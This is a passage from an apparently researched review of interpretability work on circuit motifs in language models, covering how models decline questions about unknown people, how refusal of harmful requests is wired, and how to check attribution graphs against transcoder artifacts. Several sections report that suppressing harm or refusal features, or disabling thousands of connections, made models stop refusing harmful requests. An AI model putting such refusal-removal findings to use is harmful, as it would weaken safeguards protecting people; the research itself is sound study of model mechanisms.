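The column for the default matters more than the one for the output, because in a default-and-inhibit circuit the evidence has to weaken the default itself. Boosting one response can make another less likely through ordinary competition for the next token, even if neither acts on the other.

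### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to say in one word which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is invented, and the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. When given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball", so its reluctance to answer depends on the context.

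In the graph for the first word of the apology, sports features push the model to name a sport. A group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. These features are active when the model questions the premise of a request or states that it has too little information. Part of their input comes directly from features that are active in nearly any user conversation with the model. The name's tokens and a general feature for first names activate a group of "unknown name" features, which supply the rest.

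The "unknown name" features look like a second default, since any name seems to activate them unless the model recognises it. According to Lindsey and colleagues, they fire consistently on surnames, and only their place in the graph suggested that they represent unfamiliarity. Someone labelling them from example texts alone would probably call them surname features, and a survey relying on that label could miss the circuit.

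When the prompt names Michael Jordan instead of Batkin, the model answers "Basketball". The "can't answer" features fall to 10% of their level on the Batkin prompt, and the "unknown name" features fall to 4%. In the graph, features for Michael Jordan inhibit the "can't answer" features both directly and by activating "known answer" features that inhibit them.

The researchers tested this account by setting each group to a multiple of its ordinary activation:

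| Name in the question | Features changed | Strength | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | Start of an apology, 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" | +5× | Chess, 51% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10× | Chess, 39% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20× | Chess, 88% |
| Jordan | None | – | Basketball, 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", 91% |
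| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20× | Start of a refusal, 54% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20× | Basketball, 99% |

Most of these results fit the causal profile. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt also reduced both default groups to less than a third of their usual level, so the effect goes beyond competition between outputs.

The last row does not fit because the "unknown name" features should have activated the "can't answer" features, which stayed at about 8%. Stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal. Under the formula, this could happen if Jordan's fame makes k far larger than c, since adding to c has no effect until it catches up. The link between the two groups may also be weaker than it appears in the graph. Researchers could test the first explanation by partly suppressing the "known answer" features and then activating the "unknown name"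 features, which should produce a refusal if k had been too large.

The high strengths are also a problem for the other rows. Lindsey and colleagues take them as a sign that the features they found capture only part of the mechanism. Setting a feature to −20 times its usual value also reverses and magnifies all its effects instead of just removing them. When the "unknown name" features were at −20×, the "can't answer" features fell to about 7%, but the intervention may have actively inhibited them, so this result doesn't show what they would do without any input from the name. Setting the "unknown name" features to zero would be a better test of whether the chat context alone keeps the default on.

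Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the circuit as on by default for any question. The edges from the chat features support this, but the published case studies all use questions about named people, so a question about boiling an egg might never activate the "can't answer" features.

### The Karpathy paper

Lindsey and colleagues also found a mistake that the circuit may explain. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write.

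For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote their study. The model replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. When the researchers activated those features at five times their usual strength, the model called Batson a researcher with several papers but still gave no title. At fifteen times, it called him an American author and invented a book, "The Batson Principle", about ethical decisions in business.

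On the Karpathy prompt, several "known answer" features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited both default groups. Suppressing them made the default groups more active, and at −10× the model declined to name a paper. It could still identify Karpathy, describing him as the author of many influential papers on deep learning.

This matches the middle row of the first table. The model recognised the name, which weakened the default, and then produced a plausible guess. It evidently had information about Karpathy's field but not the title of a paper, so the case doesn't quite fit Anthropic's description of such errors, in which Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

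Suppressing the features at −10× again reversed them instead of only removing them. They were only weakly active, so other features may have done much of the inhibiting. If setting them to zero left the wrong answer unchanged, they would be a small part of the explanation.

Some indirect evidence suggests that familiarity makes errors harder to prevent. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that build on what a model knows about the subject from those that don't. A LLaMA model trained to refuse on 1,000 examples of the second kind then refused 82% of new cases like them, but only 28% of cases that built on knowledge. Training on knowledge-based examples instead led it to refuse only 33% of new knowledge-based cases. This is what one would expect if familiarity suppresses a default. But the paper's explanation is that the model's internal states vary too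 much between subjects for it to learn one rule, and the study didn't look for an inhibitory circuit.

### Known and unknown entities in open models

Before attribution graphs were published, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders in *Do I Know This Entity?* to find features for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other, then picked the features whose lowest score across the four types was highest.

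The features cover very different subjects. The "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the "known" feature is active on the real names. The best features were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Boosting the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100%. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while boosting the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

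This is strong evidence that recognising an entity affects whether a model answers, but weaker evidence that familiarity suppresses a default refusal. If the "known" feature inhibited such a default, boosting it should have produced many more answers. The pattern is also the reverse of the one in Claude, where activating "known answer" features readily produced an invented answer but activating "unknown name" features failed to produce a refusal about Jordan. In Gemma, boosting the "unknown" feature made the model refuse even a question about a famous basketball player. The two studies used different kinds of features, and Ferrando and colleagues steered at about twice the size of the whole residual stream, so the strengths aren't comparable.

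In the Gemma result, the model may refuse partly because it never retrieves facts about the entity. Some attention heads fetch these facts from the entity's name, and they attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Boosting the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the entity was known. An attribution graph with fixed attention can't show this mechanism.

Another gap is that Ferrando and colleagues discarded every entity that was neither clearly known nor clearly unknown. This made the two groups easier to compare, but it removed partly familiar entities such as Karpathy, for which the formula predicts the most interesting errors.

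Later work in open models has reused these features more often than it has tested the circuit. For instance, *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to make a model forget chosen subjects. In the five-organisation review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give examples of findings from attribution graphs on open models. These examples include two-hop lookup but no circuit in which a known entity suppresses a refusal.

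The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* comes closer to a replication because it uses attribution graphs and the same two names. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave basketball a probability of 72.8%. For Batkin, its top answer was golf, at 12.1%. Boosting the Jordan features on the Batkin prompt raised basketball from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer. The post calls this an induced hallucination, but the model was already guessing. These prompts have no chat format, so there was probably no default to suppress, and the Jordan features may only have promoted basketball directly.

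The default may not exist in every chat model either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that on PopQA, a set of factual questions, a small Llama model refused 62.9% of the time and a Qwen model only 1.7%. A survey of the Qwen model would probably find few cases of a suppressed refusal.

The Llama model also seems to have separate signals for whether to answer and whether an answer is correct. A probe trained on its internal state predicted failures (refusals and wrong answers) 24.9 percentage points better than a baseline that used the prompt's text. Without the refusals, the margin was still 20.8 points. So a model could decide to answer without fully using the information it has about an error, though the study didn't trace a circuit.

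### The same roles in another task

The best evidence from an open model comes from a study of introspection rather than facts about people. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a direction representing a concept such as "bread" to the internal state of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It sometimes said yes, but never when they had injected nothing.

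Tracing the circuit revealed "gate" features that promote the answer "No" by default. Features in the layers soon after the injection, called evidence carriers, respond to it and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. The circuit has all three necessary roles, with the question as the context, but its default is a denial instead of an apology.

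Both defaults seem to come from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The base version of Gemma3-27B lacks the circuit and reported an injected thought about 42% of the time, whether or not there was one. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise guessed a sport for Batkin when the prompt didn't resemble a chat.

The default "No" is also distinct from refusal, though refusal seems to add to it. Removing the directions associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, and the circuit remained. In the formula, c may have become smaller, so weaker evidence could overcome it. The task is artificial, since ordinary text doesn't inject concepts this way. The result is good evidence that the same roles can recur in another model, but it doesn't help estimate how common they are.

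Claude 3.5 Haiku may use a similar circuit to choose the language of a reply. When it gives the opposite of "small", quotation marks in an English sentence activate features that suppress a second group of features. This second group promotes words for "large" in other languages and suppresses the English word. Lindsey and colleagues call this a double inhibitory effect. It is only a candidate for the motif, because they don't report whether context alone activates the second group.

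### Refusing harmful requests

A refusal of a dangerous request can begin with the same words as the apology about Batkin, so the two could easily be counted as one motif. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model refused, although it will write an advertisement for either substance alone.

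In the graph, features for the two chemicals activate features for the danger of mixing them. These activate "harmful request" features, then refusal features, and finally the "I" that begins the apology. The graph for "How do I make a bomb?" has a similar sequence. Specific evidence switches the refusal on, the opposite of its effect in the Jordan example.

The chat context does contribute to these refusals, so the difference from a default depends on whether context is enough by itself. A simple formula for refusing a harmful request is

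max(0, c + h − t)

where h is the input from signs of harm and t is a threshold. With c = 3 and t = 5, the context alone gives 0. Adding harm of h = 4 gives 2. A default would be active without any harm, and something would have to suppress it before the model could help with a harmless request.

The interventions support the threshold formula. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia, the refusal features fell and the model wrote the advertisement, though it eventually added a warning. If refusal had been the default, removing the evidence of harm should have left it in place. They again used negative multiples, so the test isn't perfect, but the graph shows no sign of a default refusal that only harmlessness can switch off.

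To see whether this structure was general, they built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals. They ranked features by average influence and found several dozen that were consistently influential. They then used the fixed weights between features to see how these were connected. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail or assassination, feed more general features for harmful requests, so many kinds of evidence lead to the same response. The specific features are mostly active in ordinary text, while the general ones are active in chats, so later training may have connected concepts that the model already had.

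*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) is also consistent with a funnel. It traces refusal to connections that build up an internal refusal signal. On 64 harmful prompts, disabling 3,000 of these connections reduced the refusal rate from 93.8% to 20.3%.

In the bleach graph, the chat and refusal features inhibit the features for warning the user. When the researchers suppressed the chat features, the model stopped refusing and opened with a warning in capital letters about mixing the chemicals. The roles are reversed from those in a default-and-inhibit circuit, because the danger promotes the warning and the context inhibits it.

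### Harmful framing in multiple-choice questions

Signs of harm can also suppress a response. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. It answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer.

The model usually still represented the right answer. In 93% of cases, a "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. The problem arose in the attention heads that normally select the correct option, which often attended more to the wrong one under the harmful framing.

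Goel and colleagues traced much of the effect to a single "refuse-and-redirect" feature, which is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. At the position the heads attend from, this feature combines with harm features on the text of the options to lower the attention score. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The feature did not interact significantly with the "correct answer" features. Suppressing it restored accuracy to 93%.

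This resembles a default-and-inhibit circuit in outline, with the right answer as the default and harm as the evidence against it. However, an intervention contradicts the causal profile. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option should have restored the right answer but did not do so consistently. Making the wrong option seem more harmful worked better, raising accuracy to 81%. The heads choose between two options, so the outcome depends on which one the harm features affect more.

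The result is also less like a switch than the name "default" suggests. The accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing would give, whereas a model that reliably withheld the right answer would score near zero. Near-chance accuracy fits the finding that the two options received similar amounts of attention.

A survey should record this case as a related motif, inhibition through attention. The motif may be fairly common, since Goel and colleagues found signs of similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice. Ordinary attribution graphs would not show any of these cases.

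The cases therefore fall into different groups even though several of them end in a refusal:

| Case | Response to context alone | Effect of the specific evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin, Jordan and Karpathy | Declining to answer | Weakens the default | Default-and-inhibit, with some links uncertain |
| Injected concepts | "No" | Weakens the default | Default-and-inhibit |
| Unknown entities in Gemma 2 | Not established | Promotes refusal and reduces attention to the name | Candidate |
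| Bleach and ammonia | Helping | Promotes refusal | Funnel, which shares only the output |
| Harmful framing | The right answer | Changes which option the heads attend to | Related motif |

### Finding features that aren't in the graph

A default-and-inhibit circuit can be easy to miss in an attribution graph because the graph leaves out inactive features. On the Batkin prompt, the default is active but nothing suppresses it, while on the Jordan prompt, suppression is so strong that much of the default disappears from the graph. All the roles appear in one graph only when the evidence weakens the default without switching it off, as in the middle row of the first table. Even then, pruning may remove the default because it has little influence left.

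Adding more output tokens doesn't solve this. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) combines graphs for several words of a reply to a message about suicidal thoughts, which gives a fuller account than a graph for one word. But each graph starts from the 10,000 most influential active features, so a default that stays suppressed throughout the reply would still be missing.

Lindsey and colleagues recovered the circuit by comparing two prompts. A survey could follow the same procedure:

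1. Build a graph for a prompt that produces the default response, and list the features that promote it.
2. Change the evidence and as little else as possible, for example by replacing an invented name with a famous one of similar length.
3. Find the listed features that are now weaker or inactive, and add them to the second graph.
4. Calculate their incoming edges and test the negative ones by intervention.

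The fourth step needs no new formula, because an edge is calculated the same way whether or not its target is active. For the well-known subject in the first table, the default feature receives an input of 5 from the context and −6 from the evidence. The sum is −1, so the feature is inactive, and an ordinary graph leaves out both the feature and the edge that inhibited it.

A feature that is active on one prompt and inactive on the other hasn't necessarily been inhibited. It may have lost its positive input. These invented numbers show the difference:

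| Inactive feature | Prompt | Positive input | Negative input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can't answer" | Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | 5 | −6 | −1 |
| "Harmful request" | Write an advertisement for bleach | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The sums are the same, but without the inhibition only the first feature would be active, if its threshold is below 5. A survey should therefore compare the positive and negative inputs separately on both prompts. If the positive input stays about the same and the negative input grows, the pair is a good candidate for the motif.

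Contrasting pairs require guessing what the evidence is, which is a serious limitation for arbitrary prompts. It's easy to replace a name, but harder to know what to change in a line of dialogue. Searching every inactive feature is also difficult, because the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and nearly all of them are inactive on any given prompt for uninteresting reasons.

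Research on image models suggests a way to narrow the search. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers have studied inhibition much less than excitation, partly because a unit's output looks the same however far its input falls below zero. They looked for images that strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. For language models, a survey could rank inactive features by their total positive input or total negative input, whichever is smaller in magnitude. In the table above, "can't answer" would score 5 and "harmful request" only 1. Anthropic's researchers have suggested another approach, suppressing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones come on. This could miss a default that two features suppress independently, since either one might be enough to keep it off.

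If declining is Claude 3.5 Haiku's default for every question, nearly every answer it gives should involve this motif, yet a survey of single graphs might find almost no instances. A survey should therefore report how many prompts it tested with a contrasting pair or a search of inactive features, and record the rest as untested, not as lacking the motif.

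## Checking that a motif belongs to the model and not to the tool

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, not the original model. A motif that recurs in such graphs might therefore come from the transcoder, the pruning or the choice of nodes. Interventions are the main safeguard against this, but some are guaranteed to produce results that match the graph.

### Constrained patching

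Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs with a method they call constrained patching. To suppress a layer-1 feature over layers 1 to 5, for example, they would take these steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Multiply the feature's activation by a chosen factor, and calculate how this changes the feature's contribution to the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 5.
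3. Fix those five outputs at their recorded values plus the change.
4. Let the model compute the later layers as usual, but with the recorded attention patterns.

Adding the change at each layer while the model runs would be simpler, but it could count the same effect twice, because part of what a cross-layer feature adds at layer 3 may already follow from what it adds at layer 2.

Fixing the outputs also blocks indirect effects within the patched range. Suppose feature A activates B in layer 3, which activates C in layer 5. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, suppressing A weakens B, but the weaker B can't affect C. On the acronym prompt, the "Analytics" features act mainly through groups in layer 13 and beyond. Suppressing them therefore has less effect on "DAG" if the patched range includes those later groups, so a badly chosen range can make a real step look false.

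The opposite problem is that the method nearly guarantees some confirmations. With attention fixed, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is simple arithmetic. If the range ends at the layer where t takes its input, multiplying the activation of s by M changes the preactivation of t by

Δh(t) = (M − 1) × A(s→t)

This is just the edge weight from the graph multiplied by a known number. When M is 0, an edge of 2.0 disappears and the preactivation falls by 2.0. Both ends of the edge are transcoder vectors, so the result would hold even if the transcoder had learned the wrong features. Ameisen and colleagues say that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges. A real test must check whether the effects continue past the first edge, from B to C and on to the output.

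The table applies this to the three main motifs.

| Motif | Nearly guaranteed if the graph has the edge | A real test |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop lookup | Suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas" | Swapping "Texas" for "California" produces "Sacramento" |
| Planning ahead | Suppressing the plan weakens the features it feeds directly | The model rewrites the lead-in to suit another word |
| Default-and-inhibit | Suppressing the inhibitor strengthens the default | The model declines to answer |

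Even a change in the output can be uninformative. Researchers label a feature "say Austin" because it promotes "Austin", so suppressing it should make "Austin" less likely whatever the rest of the graph looks like.

Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the features within the range and so allows indirect effects there. But it relies on the transcoder again at every layer, so errors can build up. For a survey, it's more practical to keep constrained patching, set the range in advance and leave the nearly guaranteed results out of the count of successful tests.

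### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well graphs predict the effect of one feature on another. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in turn, patching three layers each time, and recorded the relative change in later features. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores, which include indirect paths. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the scores and the measured changes had the same ranking.

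A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that graphs show which features matter to which others, but it is weaker evidence for a motif. Influence has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the size of each change, ignoring direction. A graph with all its signs reversed would get the same score, even though it would show every inhibitor as a promoter. Some of the direct effects that constrained patching nearly guarantees probably also raise the correlation.

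A broader test is for mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether the replacement model reaches its results by the same steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the internal state of both models, with attention fixed in both, and compared how the change spread. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction and 0 that their directions were unrelated.

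The local replacement model and the original model agreed less with every further layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the replacement model doesn't recalculate the denominators that the original uses to rescale its activations. Larger transcoders reconstruct the original model's activations more accurately, but they were slightly worse on direction and much worse on size, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more faithful graph.

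These results seem to conflict with the many successful experiments on individual prompts. One likely reason is that those experiments test coarser predictions. Researchers usually change a whole group of features and check only whether another group rises or falls, often using the range of layers with the largest effect. In a survey, a short connection between nearby layers therefore deserves more trust than a long chain, which needs its own intervention at each step.

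### Steps that depend on the transcoder

To measure how much the transcoder changes the number of steps in a graph, Ameisen and colleagues use the average path length from the prompt's tokens to the output, giving stronger paths more weight. In the invented graph of S, P, Q and O without the error node, the direct path has a strength of 0.2, the two paths with two edges have a combined strength of 0.7, and the path with three edges has a strength of 0.1. The average path length is

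0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.9

For a prompt with an analogy about capitals, the average was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The language model was the same, so the difference comes entirely from the tool.

Some of the steps missing from the cross-layer graph may exist in the original model. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, a group of Copenhagen features activates a Denmark feature, which starts a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this chain. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also contains the chain, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here.

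The repeated Copenhagen features could plausibly be amplifying information from an early layer. In many models, the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, and the model rescales them before each use, so early information fades unless later layers amplify it.

If the transcoder misses one feature in a long series, the path in a per-layer graph breaks and the researcher can't trace it any further back. A two-hop lookup could then lose its source in the per-layer graph but keep it in the cross-layer one.

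A simple precaution is to count changes of concept instead of nodes. If a survey merges consecutive nodes with the same label, seven Copenhagen features in a row become one step, and a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin has the same length with either transcoder. Merging doesn't help with a chain that alternates between Copenhagen and Denmark. Such a chain would appear as mutual reinforcement only in the per-layer survey, and comparing the surveys alone couldn't establish whether that motif was real.

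Transcoders can also make a computation look more fragmented than it is. Models seem to find a rhyme for "bent" using separate features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as features for the rhyme itself. In the five-organisation review, Lindsey and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces. Someone surveying graphs could easily report "several heuristics combine to produce the answer" as a common motif when they were only seeing feature splitting.

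One way to check a transcoder is to try it on a task that researchers already understand. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses cross-layer transcoders trained on the small model GPT-2 to trace how it continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the transcoders immediately yielded useful features, but the mechanism they showed differed somewhat from the known circuit. Many features were active only for a narrow range of years, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Transcoders probably produce such narrow features because their training rewards having few features active at once.

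### Lookup tables or a helix

The choice of tool also seems to affect which algorithm researchers find. Transcoder graphs show lookup-table features, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, started instead from the model's representation of numbers. They found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. Distance along the helix represents a number's size, and angles represent its remainders after division by numbers such as 10. The model could then add by rotation, as a clock hand moves from 11 to 2 when three hours pass.

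Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like this one. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not for keeping neighbouring numbers close together. The transcoder can therefore replace a continuous curve with many separate features, each covering a small part of the curve.

There is also a mathematical reason for lookup tables to appear in transcoder graphs. Suppose a feature gets one contribution from the first number in a sum, p(x), another from the second, q(y), and a constant c:

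h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + c

It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature that adds one contribution from each operand, and is active when their total exceeds a threshold, can't detect a sum in one step. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both totals must exceed the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four contributions, so at least one of them must exceed it too, and the feature is also active on a sum that isn't 5. The graph therefore needs an intermediate step, which the lookup tables provide.

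Ameisen and colleagues point out that the same restriction applies to neurons that compare a sum of inputs with a threshold. But many recent models have gated neurons, which multiply two sums together and so can avoid the restriction. A transcoder trained on such a model might need a lookup step that the model doesn't.

The two accounts may still overlap. Ameisen and colleagues note that some of their features resemble neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe with repeating waves, but others, such as features for answers beginning with 95, don't fit that description. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons directly, had also found parallel rules of thumb about the size and final digits of a sum. The 18-layer model's addition features are similar to Claude 3.5 Haiku's but less precise. Several tools and models therefore provide good evidence that separate pathways combine to give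 the answer. The lookup table is less certain, and a survey should record it as part of the transcoder's account until another method confirms it.

### Changing the threshold or the attribution method

Pruning can make or remove a motif even when the transcoder stays the same. Parekh measures this by pruning one graph in several ways and giving each edge a stability score:

s(e) = number of settings that keep edge e / total number of settings

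In one example, three settings produced graphs with 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges. The average Jaccard overlap between pairs of graphs was only 0.13, but this was because the graphs differed in size. Each smaller graph was entirely contained in the larger ones, so the settings changed how many edges were kept but not which were ranked most important. The "consensus" of edges that survived all three settings was therefore the same as the smallest graph.

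A grid of 25 pruning settings is more informative. Only 180 edges appeared in all 25 graphs, fewer than in any single graph, so the settings must have differed in which edges they kept as well as how many. Those 180 edges still accounted for 72% of the influence on the output. Parekh describes the choice of transcoder as another source of uncertainty, but varied only the pruning and left transcoder comparisons to future work.

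Parekh also tested whether the stable parts of a graph matter to the original model by setting half of the model's internal states to zero and restoring some of them. On 17 of 20 prompts, restoring states at the layers and positions of stable nodes helped more than restoring comparable states. When Parekh used states from another prompt instead of zeros, the number fell to 13. Because the experiment restored whole internal states, it gives evidence that the locations of the stable nodes matter, but no evidence about the edges between them.

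A motif needs all its edges at once, so it is usually less stable than any of them. For a motif m with k edges, the stability s(m) lies within these limits:

1 − Σ (1 − s(e)) ≤ s(m) ≤ the lowest s(e)

where the sum runs over its edges. If each of three edges survives 80% of the settings, the whole motif might survive anywhere from 40% to 80% of them. It's therefore better to measure the stability of the motif directly, after grouping features into supernodes. One feature can then replace another in the same role without making the motif disappear.

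Requiring a motif to appear under every setting would be too strict. In Parekh's example with three settings, the edges that appeared in only one or two of the graphs carried 45% of the influence. Inhibitory edges may be among the first edges lost, as in the invented graph where P inhibits Q.

The method of scoring nodes also matters. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked neurons with two versions of the same attribution method, which differ in how they treat effects that pass through other neurons. The two rankings shared 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024. A motif that depends on the most influential nodes is therefore more likely to survive such a change than one that depends on minor nodes.

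### Building graphs from neurons

Neurons offer an independent check because they are part of the model, so using them requires no second model and leaves no error nodes. The main objections have been that a circuit would include too many neurons and that each neuron would be too hard to interpret.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested the first objection in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They kept the neurons with the highest attribution scores, set the others to their average activations, and calculated

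faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline)

The score is how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one, and the baseline is the score when every neuron is set to its average activation. About 200 neurons brought faithfulness close to 1, and a circuit built from sparse autoencoder features needed about as many nodes. Much of the improvement over earlier work came from using individual neurons' activations instead of the combined output of each MLP layer, which had needed circuits about 100 times larger.

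The circuits were much less sparse in their connections, and it took about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. A list of 200 neurons is manageable, but we would learn little from counting wiring motifs among 100,000 edges without heavy pruning or grouping.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their method found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand. These formed six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" altered the most likely answer in a way that fitted the group's role. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

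This is the clearest case of a motif that appears with both transcoders and neurons. The main weakness is that the researchers knew which groups to look for. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, according to its description, and the other to various places in Texas. Someone who had never seen the original graph might well have put both in the "Texas" group. The interventions are better evidence than the labels, though the researchers chose an intervention strength for each group.

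The intermediate does not always remain after the change to neurons. Patel and colleagues, for example, lost the Vermont group when they made this change. Evidence from neurons therefore supports the motif as a whole, but may not support a particular instance of it.

### What readable neurons would mean for motifs

Recent work on individual neurons bears on the second objection. If Cammarata is right that most neuron poles have one main job, a real motif should usually be visible without a transcoder, and one that appears only in transcoder graphs is suspect. But he presents the claim about poles as a working hypothesis and says the exact share of such poles depends on choices such as how many weak activations to count.

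Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's activity into "modes" according to which other parts of the model it interacts with. Most of the neurons they studied had a single mode or one that clearly dominated, but a survey may still have to treat some neurons as playing different roles on different prompts. This is the opposite of feature splitting in transcoders, where a survey has to merge several features that play one role. The method suits motifs well because it defines a neuron's role by its connections as well as by the texts that activate it.

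Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of cases, so a neuron can usually have one label on a given prompt. But the texts that activate the neuron may not supply that label. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" on a prompt about who wrote a Gospel and on one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, yet its automatic description doesn't mention the name.

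They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This could help with the problem of repeated steps. Researchers could build a graph from neurons, merge the neurons that contribute the same thing at different layers, and still look up the original sequence, which a cross-layer transcoder discards.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. This makes failed interventions harder to interpret. If suppressing one "Texas" neuron has no effect, the model may have several others.

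A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. This comparison would be useful for studying default-and-inhibit circuits, which seem to arise in post-training. Transcoders trained separately on the two versions would have different features, so a researcher would have to match the features before comparing them.

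Scale is the main difficulty. inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed on each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. By comparison, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, though it reconstructs the model less accurately. The figure of 200 neurons for verb agreement is consistent with these larger counts, because preserving one choice between two verbs takes fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. But ordinary text is closer to the case of preserving all predictions, so a neuron graph for an arbitrary prompt may need far more pruning than the published examples.

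The evidence from outside transcoders differs between the main motifs:

| Motif | Found with transcoders in | Evidence without transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop lookup | Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B | Neuron groups in Llama 3.1 8B, with interventions |
| Planning ahead | Claude 3.5 Haiku and larger Qwen-3 models | Steering of the whole internal state in open models, with mixed results |
| Default-and-inhibit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 that affect refusal, but no established default |

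Sparse autoencoders are also learned from the model's activations, so they are a less independent check than neurons or the whole internal state. Arora and colleagues traced three more tasks with neurons and report that the results support the same conclusions, so two-hop lookup may not be the only motif that can be recovered with neurons.

### Repeating the survey

To find out which motifs depend on the tool, researchers can repeat a survey with the same prompts, target tokens and motif definitions, changing one thing at a time:

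1. **A second dictionary.** Use a per-layer transcoder if the first was cross-layer, or the reverse. Two transcoders of the same kind could share the same distortion. Merge consecutive nodes with the same label before comparing the graphs.
2. **A second threshold.** Prune the original graphs again, for example at 0.9 as well as 0.8. This is cheap because it doesn't require new graphs.
3. **Neurons.** Rebuild the graphs, or a random subset of them, with neurons as nodes. Label the neurons by what they contribute as well as by what activates them, and don't tell the labellers which groups appeared in the transcoder graphs.
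4. **A second model.** Use a model from another family, with its own transcoder, and record whether it gives the same output on each prompt.

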